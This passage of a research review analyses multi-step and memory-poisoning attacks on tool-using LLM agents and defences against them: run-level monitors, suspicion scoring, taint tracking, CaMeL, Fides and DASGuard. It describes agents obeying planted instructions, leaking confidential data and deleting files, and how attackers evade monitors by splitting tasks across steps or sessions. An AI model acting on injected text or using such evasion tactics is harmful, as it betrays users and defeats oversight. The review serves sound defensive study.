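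The wording of the file affected how often the models recognised it as an attack. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called it one in a third of its sessions when the wording was forceful, but in none when the wording was mild. The forceful files were also longer, at 601 to 702 words compared with 382 to 420, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of tone.

An attack can succeed even when the agent has no way to recall its memory, if the original document is still available. Leong repeated the test without the recall tool on other models. Some searched the document store again, found the planted rule and followed it. The attack succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 on gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 on GLM-5. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 leaked data in 74 of 99 runs when Leong removed only the recall tool, and in none of 285 when Leong also removed document search. Deleting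 a poisoned record may therefore not stop the attack unless the developer also removes the document it came from.

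## How can ordinary-looking actions add up to a harmful one?

An attacker can split a harmful action into steps, as well as splitting up the text that asks for it. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the organisation. Office agents do each of these things routinely, usually without harm. Together, they are harmful here because they send confidential information to an outsider.

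### What a single call reveals

A detector that scores one tool call at a time has only part of this information. When the agent reads the file, the detector receives the file's name but not where the contents will go. When the agent sends the email, the detector receives the recipient and the text but not the text's source.

For example, the summary might mention that sales rose 12% last quarter. The email is harmless if the agent took that figure from published results, but it is a leak if the figure came from draft accounts. The two emails can be identical word for word, so a detector that scores only the call must give them the same score and will flag both or neither at any threshold.

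Suppose that in 10,000 runs, an agent reads a confidential file in 500 and sends an email outside the organisation in 1,000. It does both in 20 runs, one of which is a leak. Flagging every run with a confidential read would catch the leak but raise 500 alarms, and flagging every run with an outside email would raise 1,000. Flagging only the runs with both would raise 20. Nineteen of those would still be false alarms, perhaps because the finance department regularly sends draft accounts to an outside auditor. To separate the leak from these, a detector would also need information about who wanted the email sent and whether they had the right to send it.

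Real calls often give away more than this. The recipient's address may be unfamiliar, or the email may contain a password.

### Who leads the agent from step to step

Papers on divided actions cover three threat models, and often report them together. In the simplest, the user is the attacker. A dishonest employee, or someone who has stolen an employee's account, asks the agent to find a file, then to summarise it, then to email the summary.

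In another case, the user is honest, but documents the agent retrieves while working on the user's task contain planted content. One directs the agent to the file, and another gives it a reason to send the summary.

An attacker can plant files that take effect later. A note in a project folder might require an appendix in every weekly report, and a settings file might define the appendix as a summary of a confidential file. The information leaks when the user asks for the weekly report and the agent sends it to the usual outside readers.

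*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a series of steps, each with a user's instruction, an action, an observation and a reply. A malicious user replaces some of the instructions, and planted content replaces some of the observations. A planted file also enters the run as an observation, but the agent finds it in its own workspace, possibly long after the attacker put it there.

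Only attacks that use planted content or files are indirect prompt injections. Attacks by the user are closer to jailbreaks, and a filter that scans documents has nothing to detect. A monitor such as AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's actions with the user's goal, may also miss them, because the agent is doing what its user asked.

### When the user is the attacker

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attack that a malicious user could carry out. A planning model writes a chain of two to six tool calls, and only the last one does harm. The program runs the chain in a simulated application and revises any call that fails. Another model then writes harmless-sounding requests that would lead the agent to make every call except the last. The researchers insert these requests and calls into the agent's history, as if they had already happened. An attacking model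 then has up to three turns to get the agent to make the last call.

In one example, an agent compresses a document and deletes the original as a duplicate. The user then asks it to clear out old archives, and deleting them destroys the only remaining copy.

Across 483 cases and eight models, the attack succeeded 80.0% of the time after one turn and 91.2% after three. The three-turn rate was above 90% for every model except Magistral-Small, at 77.8%, which sometimes could not finish the task. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

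The attacker had two large advantages. The planning model knew every tool, file and account in the application, as an insider might, and the agent never had to agree to the earlier steps, because the researchers had invented them. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could also forge a history, since some programs accept earlier messages as input. An ordinary user would have to get the agent to actually take each step, and the test doesn't measure how often that would work.

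In MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark from *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Xu Li and others, 2026), a malicious user also divides a harmful task into several requests. When Li and colleagues used its method to write 124 attacks on their own simulated applications, 53.2% succeeded. A judging model found that 27.4% of the prompts looked harmful, compared with none of the prompts from Li and colleagues' own method. The 53.2% success rate may be too low, because some of the attacks relied on tools that the applications lacked.

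*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much higher average success rate for MT-AgentRisk, 84% across six models without a defence. Li and colleagues wrote new attacks for their own applications, so the two figures cover different tasks. Neither figure shows whether dividing the tasks helped the attacks, because for that we would need success rates for the same tasks requested all at once.

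Jiang and colleagues' benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated applications and covers five kinds of attack, two of which are carried out by malicious users. In tool chaining, the attacker divides a harmful task into separate tool calls. In intent hijacking, the attacker spends several turns persuading the agent to do the whole task. Averaged over six models, tool chaining succeeded 90.8% of the time and intent hijacking 56.4%. But not every step in the chains was ordinary. In one example, the user asks the agent to add openly dangerous text to a document under a harmless description, and a detector that read only that call could have caught it.

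Malicious users have also split up tasks in real attacks. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on a spying campaign in which attackers broke their work into small, innocent-looking requests.

### When planted content leads the agent

Jiang and colleagues' task injection is the closest match to the second threat model, in which the user is honest. The attacker plants several messages in the material the agent retrieves. The messages first lead the agent through an intermediate step, such as a search that seems to help with the user's task, rather than demanding the harmful action at once. For comparison, the researchers planted a single message that told the agent to put the attacker's task first. The table shows attack success rates, including those for tool chaining by a malicious user.

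| Model | One planted message | Several planted messages | Tool chaining by a malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never followed the planted messages, but it carried out nearly three-quarters of the malicious users' chains. GPT-5.1 shows a similar gap. The harmful tasks also differed between the two kinds of attack, so the gap may not come entirely from who was leading the agent. Still, a developer worried about planted emails would learn little from an average over all five kinds of attack. The paper's overall figure for GPT-5.1, 69.9%, is also wrong because it leaves out task injection. The average of all five is 60.2%.

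Even when each tool call in these attacks looks ordinary, the planted text may give a text classifier something to detect. In one example, the text imitates system messages and cites an invented company policy.

Another of the attacks, objective drifting, divides its influence on the agent into many small pieces. The user tells a shopping agent to buy the cheapest suitable product, and the attacker adds praise for expensive products to the pages the agent reads. In one run, the agent bought a $49.99 shirt instead of a $13.71 one. The purchase is an ordinary action and looks wrong only when compared with the user's instruction and the other prices. Such attacks succeeded 92.2% of the time on Qwen-3 but only 5.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

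### When a planted file starts a later step

*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that use planted files, with a benchmark called ClawTrojan. The attacker controls outside content, such as a downloaded note or a tool's output, but not the user's requests. The agent works in a simulated version of OpenClaw, the personal assistant used in some of the memory tests. Over several steps, the agent saves, copies or trusts the attacker's text, and a later request from the user leads it to act on that text. In some cases the attacker also splits the instruction, putting the target in one file and the permission to act in another.

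The benchmark's 339 attacks contain 919 malicious steps, about 2.7 per attack. A judging model classified each step as successful or not. Some steps do no damage themselves and only put the attacker's rule in place.

| Model | Malicious steps that succeeded | Attacks in which every malicious step succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.1% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0% | 74.3% |

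The 95.5% for GPT-5.4 is therefore a rate per step. The last column is closer to the chance that a whole attack works, but it doesn't come from continuous runs. Each step started from its own prepared workspace, with the attacker's earlier text already in place, so a rule the agent failed to save in one step could still be there in the next. The steps therefore succeeded or failed largely independently, and 0.955^2.7 is 0.88, close to the measured 89.1%.

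Tan and colleagues also built the benchmark in a way that favours high success on GPT-5.4. They tried each attack on that model, repaired it if it did not produce the intended result, and then checked it on GLM-5.1. The 95.5% therefore largely measures how often attacks that had already worked on GPT-5.4 worked again. The selection process they describe did not involve DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its results, which are lower but still high, are better evidence of how the attacks would do on a new model.

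As a baseline, Tan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two older benchmarks of single-step injections against agents that use tools. None of the 949 attacks from AgentDojo or the 240 from InjecAgent worked. This is not a fair comparison with the 95.5%, because the older benchmarks have different tasks, goals and wording, and nobody had kept repairing their attacks until they worked on GPT-5.4. A fair baseline would put each of the 339 goals into a single planted instruction and revise it with the same care.

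### Does dividing the action help the attacker?

Dividing an action into steps has a drawback for the attacker because, as with memory attacks, every step has to work. But a longer attack gives the attacker more chances to recover from a failure, so a high success rate could come from the extra attempts and not from the division. A controlled comparison would give divided and undivided attacks the same goals, the same number of attempts and equal effort on the wording. Lee and colleagues' experiment with fragments came close, but they divided an instruction and not an action.

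Li and colleagues make the most informative comparison for actions. On 390 of their cases, they also had the attacking model request the harmful goal in a single message, without the invented history. This worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack, so most of the harmful goals did not need a chain.

Part of the 22-point difference probably comes from extra attempts, since the full attack had up to three turns and the single request had one. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success over all 483 cases rose from 87.4% after the first turn to 93.4% after the third. If the extra turns helped as much in this comparison, they account for about six of the 22 points.

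Getting past refusals doesn't seem to explain the remainder. The agent explicitly refused only 0.5% of the single requests, the same rate as for the divided attacks, so most of the single requests that failed must have failed for another reason, such as missing preparation. For instance, clearing out old archives destroys a document only if the original is already gone. The agent may also have done a safer version of the task without openly refusing, which this measure would not count as a refusal.

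Jiang and colleagues give better evidence that dividing a task gets past refusals. They kept only harmful tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused when it acted as a monitor, yet tool chaining succeeded on GPT-5.1 94.6% of the time. But a model may be stricter as a monitor than as an agent. The attacker also had up to 20 turns and could revise each request. Intent hijacking, which did not divide the task into tool calls, was limited to seven turns. On Qwen-3, successful chains took 8.5 turns on average, so many of them would have exceeded that limit.

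*HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) kept the harmful goals the same and varied the length of the conversation. On two of three sets of prompts, agents running GPT-4-turbo behaved less safely over several turns with a simulated malicious user than in a single turn. The user also had more chances to succeed in the longer conversations.

The evidence is weaker for planted content. In Jiang and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded 40% of the time with one planted message and 54% with several, averaged over six models. But the two attacks differed in more than the number of messages. The single message had fixed wording, while the messages in the longer attack were written by a model that observed the agent's tool calls and reasoning and could try up to five times.

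Extra attempts could explain much of that increase. If an attack with a 2.1% chance of success gets five independent attempts, it succeeds at least once 10% of the time, about half of the 21.5% measured on GPT-5.1. On the four weaker models, the same calculation gives higher rates than those measured. But repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. An agent that ignores a message once will often ignore it again, so the calculation overstates the effect of extra attempts alone.

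Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of turns and the number of rounds of rewording, on GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Allowing more turns raised the success rate more than allowing more rewording did, which suggests that the length of the attack itself matters. But a longer attack can divide the task more finely and also has more opportunities to succeed, and the test doesn't separate these two effects.

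### Simulated tools and model judges

Nearly all these results come from simulated applications. In ClawTrojan, for example, an "outside" message is an entry in a local file that stands in for an outbox. Simulation prevents real harm, but it can leave out obstacles such as access limits and requests for the user's approval.

Li and colleagues also tried their attack on real file and browser tools, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The attacking model knew what the tools did but not which files or data existed. The success rate fell to 35.5%, which they attribute mainly to the missing information and partly to access limits and failed calls. An attacker who improvised over several turns, without a prepared chain, succeeded on 4 of 32 tasks (12.5%). The paper presents both rates as results on the same 32 tasks, but its detailed results give 35.5% as the rate for all 139 prepared chains, so the size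 of the advantage is uncertain. Both attackers used several turns, so the comparison shows the value of preparing the chain more than the value of splitting the attack into steps.

The success rates also depend on the judge. In Li and colleagues' main test, GPT-4.1 planned the attacks, pursued them and decided whether they had worked. In the test on real tools, a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, also classified the outcomes. It counted 52.9% of the prepared attacks as complete, while GPT-4.1 counted 35.5%. Tan and colleagues also used one model, GPT-5.4, as both agent and judge, although their judge could also check which files had changed.

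## Can a monitor that follows the whole run catch what single checks miss?

A monitor that keeps a record of an agent's earlier steps can tell apart two identically worded emails by what the agent did before sending each one. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) gave one monitor only the current step and another the whole run up to that point. The second monitor missed about a quarter as many attacks by malicious users as the first, and it missed almost no prompt injections.

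A monitor that follows the whole run can store a running score, the full transcript, or a record of where each piece of data came from. A developer can also restrict what untrusted text can influence, so that safety doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

### Adding up suspicion

The design that needs the least memory stores one number per run. A detector scores each step, and the monitor adds the score to a running total and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In this invented example, an agent leaks a customer list in four steps, and the threshold is 1.

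| Step | Score | Running total | Total after subtracting 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports the customer list | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Compresses the file | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Copies it to a shared folder | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Makes the folder public | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.75 |

No single score comes near 1, but the running total passes it at the fourth step.

Long harmless runs also reach the threshold. If harmless steps score 0.05 on average, the total reaches 1 after about 20 steps. Dividing the total by the number of steps prevents this but dilutes the attack, just as harmless text dilutes an injection in a long document. In a run of 100 steps, the four malicious steps would raise the average only from 0.05 to 0.06.

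A better correction, called a cumulative sum test, is to subtract a fixed allowance from each score and never let the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.1, harmless steps lower the total by 0.05 on average, so it stays near zero in a harmless run of any length. The last column of the table shows this test applied to the attack, which a threshold of 0.7 would still catch. But an attacker can wait for the total to fall. Two ordinary steps before the last one would lower the final total to 0.65, below the threshold.

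Adding scores also works only if malicious steps score at least slightly higher than ordinary work.

Some evidence suggests that it helps to track how suspicion builds up over a run. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a covert task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, while a monitor that tracked the build-up caught it. *CASPIAN* (2026) describes a monitor for groups of cooperating agents, and this monitor's signal also grows over several turns. On the LLM Debate system, it caught 73% to 76% of attacks, depending on the kind of attack, at a 5% false positive rate. Attacks that spread through tools and memory took several turns to produce a strong enough signal, so the alarm may come late.

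### Rereading the whole run

A judging model can instead read the whole run so far each time it scores a step. It may then recognise a harmful combination even if each step looks ordinary. The program has to store the full transcript, and the model has far more to read. In a run of 100 steps with 500 tokens each, it would read about 2.5 million tokens in total, compared with 50,000 if it read only the current step each time.

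Pramod and colleagues tested this on about 6,200 transcripts. In one set of attacks, a malicious user split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests, sometimes with harmless requests in between. In the other, the user was honest, but the agent read a planted message from AgentDojo and followed it. Both monitors below used Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, to rate the agent's actions from 1 to 10. The detection rates are for thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless runs.

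| Attack | Measure | Current step only | Whole run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task divided by a malicious user | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.952 |
| Task divided by a malicious user | Attacks caught | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Prompt injection | AUROC | 0.921 | 0.985 |
| Prompt injection | Attacks caught | 81.5% | 99.7% |

This is a fair comparison of step-level and run-level checks, because the attacks, the model and the timing of the checks were the same. However, each injection came in a single message. The second monitor probably did better because it had the user's request and could recognise an action the user never asked for. A monitor that read only the request and the current action might have done nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

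A 10% false positive rate is also high, and the transcripts are synthetic. The same Gemma model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools, so its own writing may have been unusually easy for it to judge. The researchers ran the monitors on other models to check for this.

What a monitor rates matters as much as how much of the run it reads. Another version read the whole run but rated the intent in every message, including the user's and the tools'. It had an AUROC of 0.960 on divided tasks but only 0.521 on injections, where even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of the harmless runs. Those runs contained the same injections as the harmful ones, but the agent had refused to follow them. The monitor was often right that the text was malicious, but the test counted these flags as false alarms because it scored the agent's behavior. Whether they are errors depends on whether the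 developer wants to know about attempted attacks or only successful ones.

### Raising the alarm at the right time

Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as well timed if it falls within a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the attacker's overall goal. They chose this window because an alarm at the first harmless request stops useful work, and one after the agent has sent the data is too late. In one transcript, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a phishing email. The agent then collects the passwords that come back, and the window closes at message 68, when it mails the stolen data to the attacker.

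The whole-run monitor raised its first alarm inside the window in 94.9% of injection attacks, but in only 43.3% of attacks that used divided tasks. The best monitor on divided tasks, which used one prompt to pick out suspicious passages and another to score them, did so in 49.5%. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same transcripts they used for the test.

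Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. An early alarm still stops an attack, but in real use these monitors would also interrupt many runs that were going to end safely. When the researchers tested runs in which the agent refused the first harmful request, most monitoring models flagged 28% to 48% of them, reacting to a request that the agent was about to turn down.

### Asking the agent to consider the whole conversation

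The agent already has the whole conversation in its input, so a developer might instruct it to think about how its actions combine. Li and colleagues tried this against STAC attacks, in which a malicious user leads an agent through a chain of ordinary tool calls. They tested different instructions on GPT-4.1.

| Added instruction | Attack success after one turn | After three turns |
|---|---|---|
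| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Text markers to separate the user's instructions from the system's | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| A list of ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise the user's intent over the whole conversation | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |

The two instructions that mention the whole conversation worked best, which suggests that models don't fully use the history unless told to. But most of the benefit disappeared when the attacker had two more turns. The best instruction lowered attack success by 28.8 percentage points after one turn but by only 6.7 after three. The agent's refusals fell from 29.8% of cases to 5.8% over the same turns.

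Li and colleagues did not test a separate monitor, so their results can't be used to compare step-level and run-level detection on these attacks. They also tested the instructions only on attacks, and an agent that weighs harms before every call may refuse some legitimate work.

### Recording where data came from

Sometimes the order of an agent's tool calls is enough to raise suspicion, even if the monitor reads none of the text. In *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, Leong (2026) points out that an agent that can read its memory only through a tool has to call that tool before it can email an address that an attacker planted in the memory. A rule that flagged this order had an AUROC of 0.956. The rule needs only the tool names in order, but a check on a single call can't apply it.

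But harmless runs can have the same order of steps as attacks. An agent that looks up a colleague's address and then emails that colleague also breaks the rule. In a larger follow-up on 13 models, harmless emails of this kind triggered the monitor every time. A better monitor would need to track who put the address into memory.

Taint tracking, which records where data came from, supplies that information. When a text arrives, the program labels it with its source, such as the user, a confidential file or a web page. When the agent writes something, the program gives the new text the labels of whatever went into it. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the program checks the labels on the contents and on the recipient. A summary of draft accounts would then carry a confidential label, which the same words taken from published results would not. The program has to store a label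 for every message, file and memory entry, along with the links between them.

In ordinary software, a program can track each value through the code. A language model mixes everything in its input, so it is hard to know which sources an answer came from. If the answer inherits the trust labels of everything in the input, one untrusted web page soon causes everything to be labeled untrusted. A monitor can instead pass on a label only when the answer repeats the source's words, but then a paraphrase removes the label.

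*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests NeuroTaint, a tracker that follows data from its source to the agent's actions. In 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint missed 13 cases where data had passed from a source to an action, and it raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses involved indirect links, such as data that the agent had reworded several times or recalled later from memory. An attacker who spread an attack over many steps would create the same conditions. Some false alarms occurred because the agent's output was on the same subject as the source, or was something the model could have known anyway.

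Other methods estimate influence directly. AgentWatcher uses attention weights. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes rerunning the agent from points where a tool returned data, to find where an injection took control. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) measure which text led to a sensitive action.

### CausalTrace

*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents CausalTrace, which builds a graph of causes over the whole run. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for managing code. The page contains a hidden instruction to create a deploy token, a password that gives programs access to the code, and send it to the attacker. The agent reads the issue and the instruction, goes to the settings, opens the tokens page, creates a token, builds a web request and sends it.

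The program first turns the record of the run into a list of actions, then links them with three types of edge:

- **Data dependency** means that one step uses data from another. The web request, for example, contains the new token.
- **State enablement** means that one step makes another possible, as opening the tokens page does for creating a token.
- **Trust transfer** covers cases where trust passes from one part of the run to another, such as when the agent treats the page's text as an instruction.

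The program then asks whether the harmful outcome would still have happened if something had blocked the injection. In the notation of causal inference, it estimates

*P*(harm | do(injection = blocked)),

where "do" means changing one cause in the graph and leaving the others alone. If the user had asked for a deploy token, the agent would have created one without the injection, so the token alone would not be evidence of an attack. In the example, the user asked only for a reaction, and the token depends entirely on the hidden text. A classifier combines this result with other features of the graph to reach a verdict. The program also follows the edges backwards from the harm and forwards from the injection, to recover the chain of steps for an investigator.

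To do this, the program has to store the agent's observations and actions for the whole run. The number of possible links between steps also grows quickly, from 21 pairs for 7 steps to 4,950 for 100 steps.

The paper's abstract reports "strong detection performance" and better results than baselines that examine content. But it gives no detection rate, no false positive rate, and no figures comparing CausalTrace with a step-level check on the same attacks.

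The method also depends on a correct graph. If the program misses the link between the hidden text and the agent's decision, it will calculate that the harm would have happened anyway. Asking whether the harm would have happened with the injection blocked doesn't suit STAC, where there may be no injection to block.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

All these monitors can fail to recognise an attack. Information-flow control instead uses ordinary code to enforce fixed rules about which data may affect which actions. An attacker can't use injected text to override these rules, however well hidden the text is.

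*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes giving each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether it is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A rule might then forbid the agent from sending email if untrusted text influenced the decision, or from sending data to anyone not allowed to read it.

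Applied simply, this would stop an agent from doing much after it had read one web page. The Fides system therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. If the main model needs a fact from the text, a separate model without tools reads the text and returns an answer in a restricted form. Suppose a user asks the assistant to remind a client if an invoice is overdue. The separate model can answer only yes or no, so an injection in the invoice could cause a wrong answer but could not make the assistant email a stranger.

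*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as names and dates from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the developer's rules before each call. Planted text can therefore change a value but can't add a step. If it replaces a colleague's email address with the attacker's, a rule on who may read the document can still block the agent from sending it.

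Agents complete fewer tasks with these defences. With CaMeL, an agent solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it. Costa and colleagues report that Fides can complete a broad range of AgentDojo's tasks while keeping its guarantees. Both designs have difficulty when the user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, because the right plan then depends on untrusted text. Developers also have to write rules for each tool, and if those rules often require the user's approval, users may get into the habit of approving everything.

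The guarantees apply only to what the rules cover, so an injection can still make a summary inaccurate. Both designs also treat the user's request as trusted, so they offer little protection against a malicious user like the one in STAC unless a separate rule limits what that user may do.

### How defences did on ClawTrojan

Tan and colleagues tested several defenses against the ClawTrojan attacks, in which planted files lead an agent to do harm at a later step. They used GPT-5.4 as the agent in every test. StruQ separates instructions from data with a fixed template, PromptShield is a text detector, and MELON replays the run to test whether a tool's output changes the agent's action. The last column comes from 92 harmless or borderline steps.

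| Defence | Malicious steps that succeeded | Attacks in which every malicious step succeeded | Harmless steps disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| StruQ | 93.8% | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| MELON | 92.6% | 83.8% | 2.2% |
| PromptShield, larger version | 88.7% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL, adapted | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |

DASGuard, Tan and colleagues' own defence, tracks where data came from across steps. When the agent tries to change a file, DASGuard first makes the change in a temporary copy and looks for new text that would act as an instruction in a sensitive place, such as the agent's memory or a skill. It can also join nearby fragments that form one instruction. It then checks where the text came from and whether the user clearly authorised it. If the user did not, DASGuard can remove the text or mark it as a quotation before saving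 the file. It blocks unauthorised outside actions, such as sending a message, because nobody can undo them.

The adapted CaMeL still let through 90.2% of the steps in attacks meant to disclose private information. Tan and colleagues used CaMeL's ideas to decide which of the agent's actions to allow, but the original design's guarantee depends on a planning model that never reads untrusted text. The result therefore doesn't refute that guarantee, though it suggests that developers can easily lose the protection when they add the checks to an existing agent.

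Tan and colleagues also tested DASGuard with parts removed. Removing its record of earlier findings raised the share of malicious steps that succeeded from 15.8% to 20.1%, while removing the labels that show where text came from raised it to 92.7%. The source labels therefore seem far more important than the record of earlier findings.

Both results need caution. Each step in the benchmark started from a prepared workspace, so the test may understate the value of remembering earlier steps. The program also uses the labels to decide when to clean a file, so removing the labels may have disabled much of the defence. The simulated workspace also made the sources easy to track, whereas a real agent's folder may contain files that someone copied from elsewhere years ago.

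DASGuard disrupted 12 of the 92 harmless steps. The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but the result suggests that users would notice the disruptions. The researchers did not test DASGuard against attackers who know how it works, leaving that to later research.

### When the history is split

A whole-run monitor needs a record of the whole run, but in a real system there may be no single component that has one. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call this context fracture. The history is split between tools, sessions and separate copies of the agent, while files and databases carry data from one to the next. In their example, an agent writes a short text and saves it to a shared file. Days later, another copy of the agent runs a routine job that emails the file to a list of contacts. The monitor on the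 second job can check the email but has no record of why the first agent wrote the text.

Their attack exploits this gap. A malicious user splits a forbidden task into requests and makes them in separate sessions, with the conversation erased in between. The files that remain hold only data, so a filter that looks for planted instructions finds none. The attack succeeded 20% to 76% of the time on six models and did better than every alternative on five of them. The paper's largest reported gain is 28 percentage points over Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually within one conversation. The gain over the strongest alternative on that model was 18 points.

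An attack counted as successful only if the agent's local safety check accepted every step, so by definition that check, which had only a partial view, missed every successful attack. One set-up also included a judge that could veto unsafe tool calls, but the success rate fell only from 81.1% to 79.2%, a difference of one task out of 53.

Collecting the requests from all the sessions still left most of the divided attacks undetected. Lin and colleagues gave the collected requests to GPT-4o-mini and asked whether they looked harmful. It flagged 60% of the Crescendo conversations. It flagged 47% of the divided attacks when it was given only the final set of small requests, and 26% when it was given the full sequence with unrelated harmless requests mixed in.

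These figures don't isolate the effect of the split. The researchers never mixed harmless requests into the Crescendo conversations, and they give no false positive rate for the judge. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. Many of the tasks were ordinary requests, such as finding how much the user spent in March 2022, that broke a rule only because the system prompt banned the agent from revealing exact values, so a judge looking for harmful intent had little to find. The researchers describe a monitor that can read the full record, including the files, but they report no results for it and so don't directly compare a partial and a complete view of the same attacks.

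Lin and colleagues suggest tagging every file an agent writes with the session, the user's request and the agent's role, so that a later monitor could check whether the file's origin fits its new use. They have not measured how much storage the tags would need or how often they would cause false alarms.

*AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. The system keeps labels in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and passes them between processes, files and network connections. In case studies with Claude Code and OpenClaw, it traced delayed attacks back to the language-model exchange that started them, and it slowed the computer by less than 8%. But the researchers have not yet measured how often it loses a label or attaches one to unrelated data.
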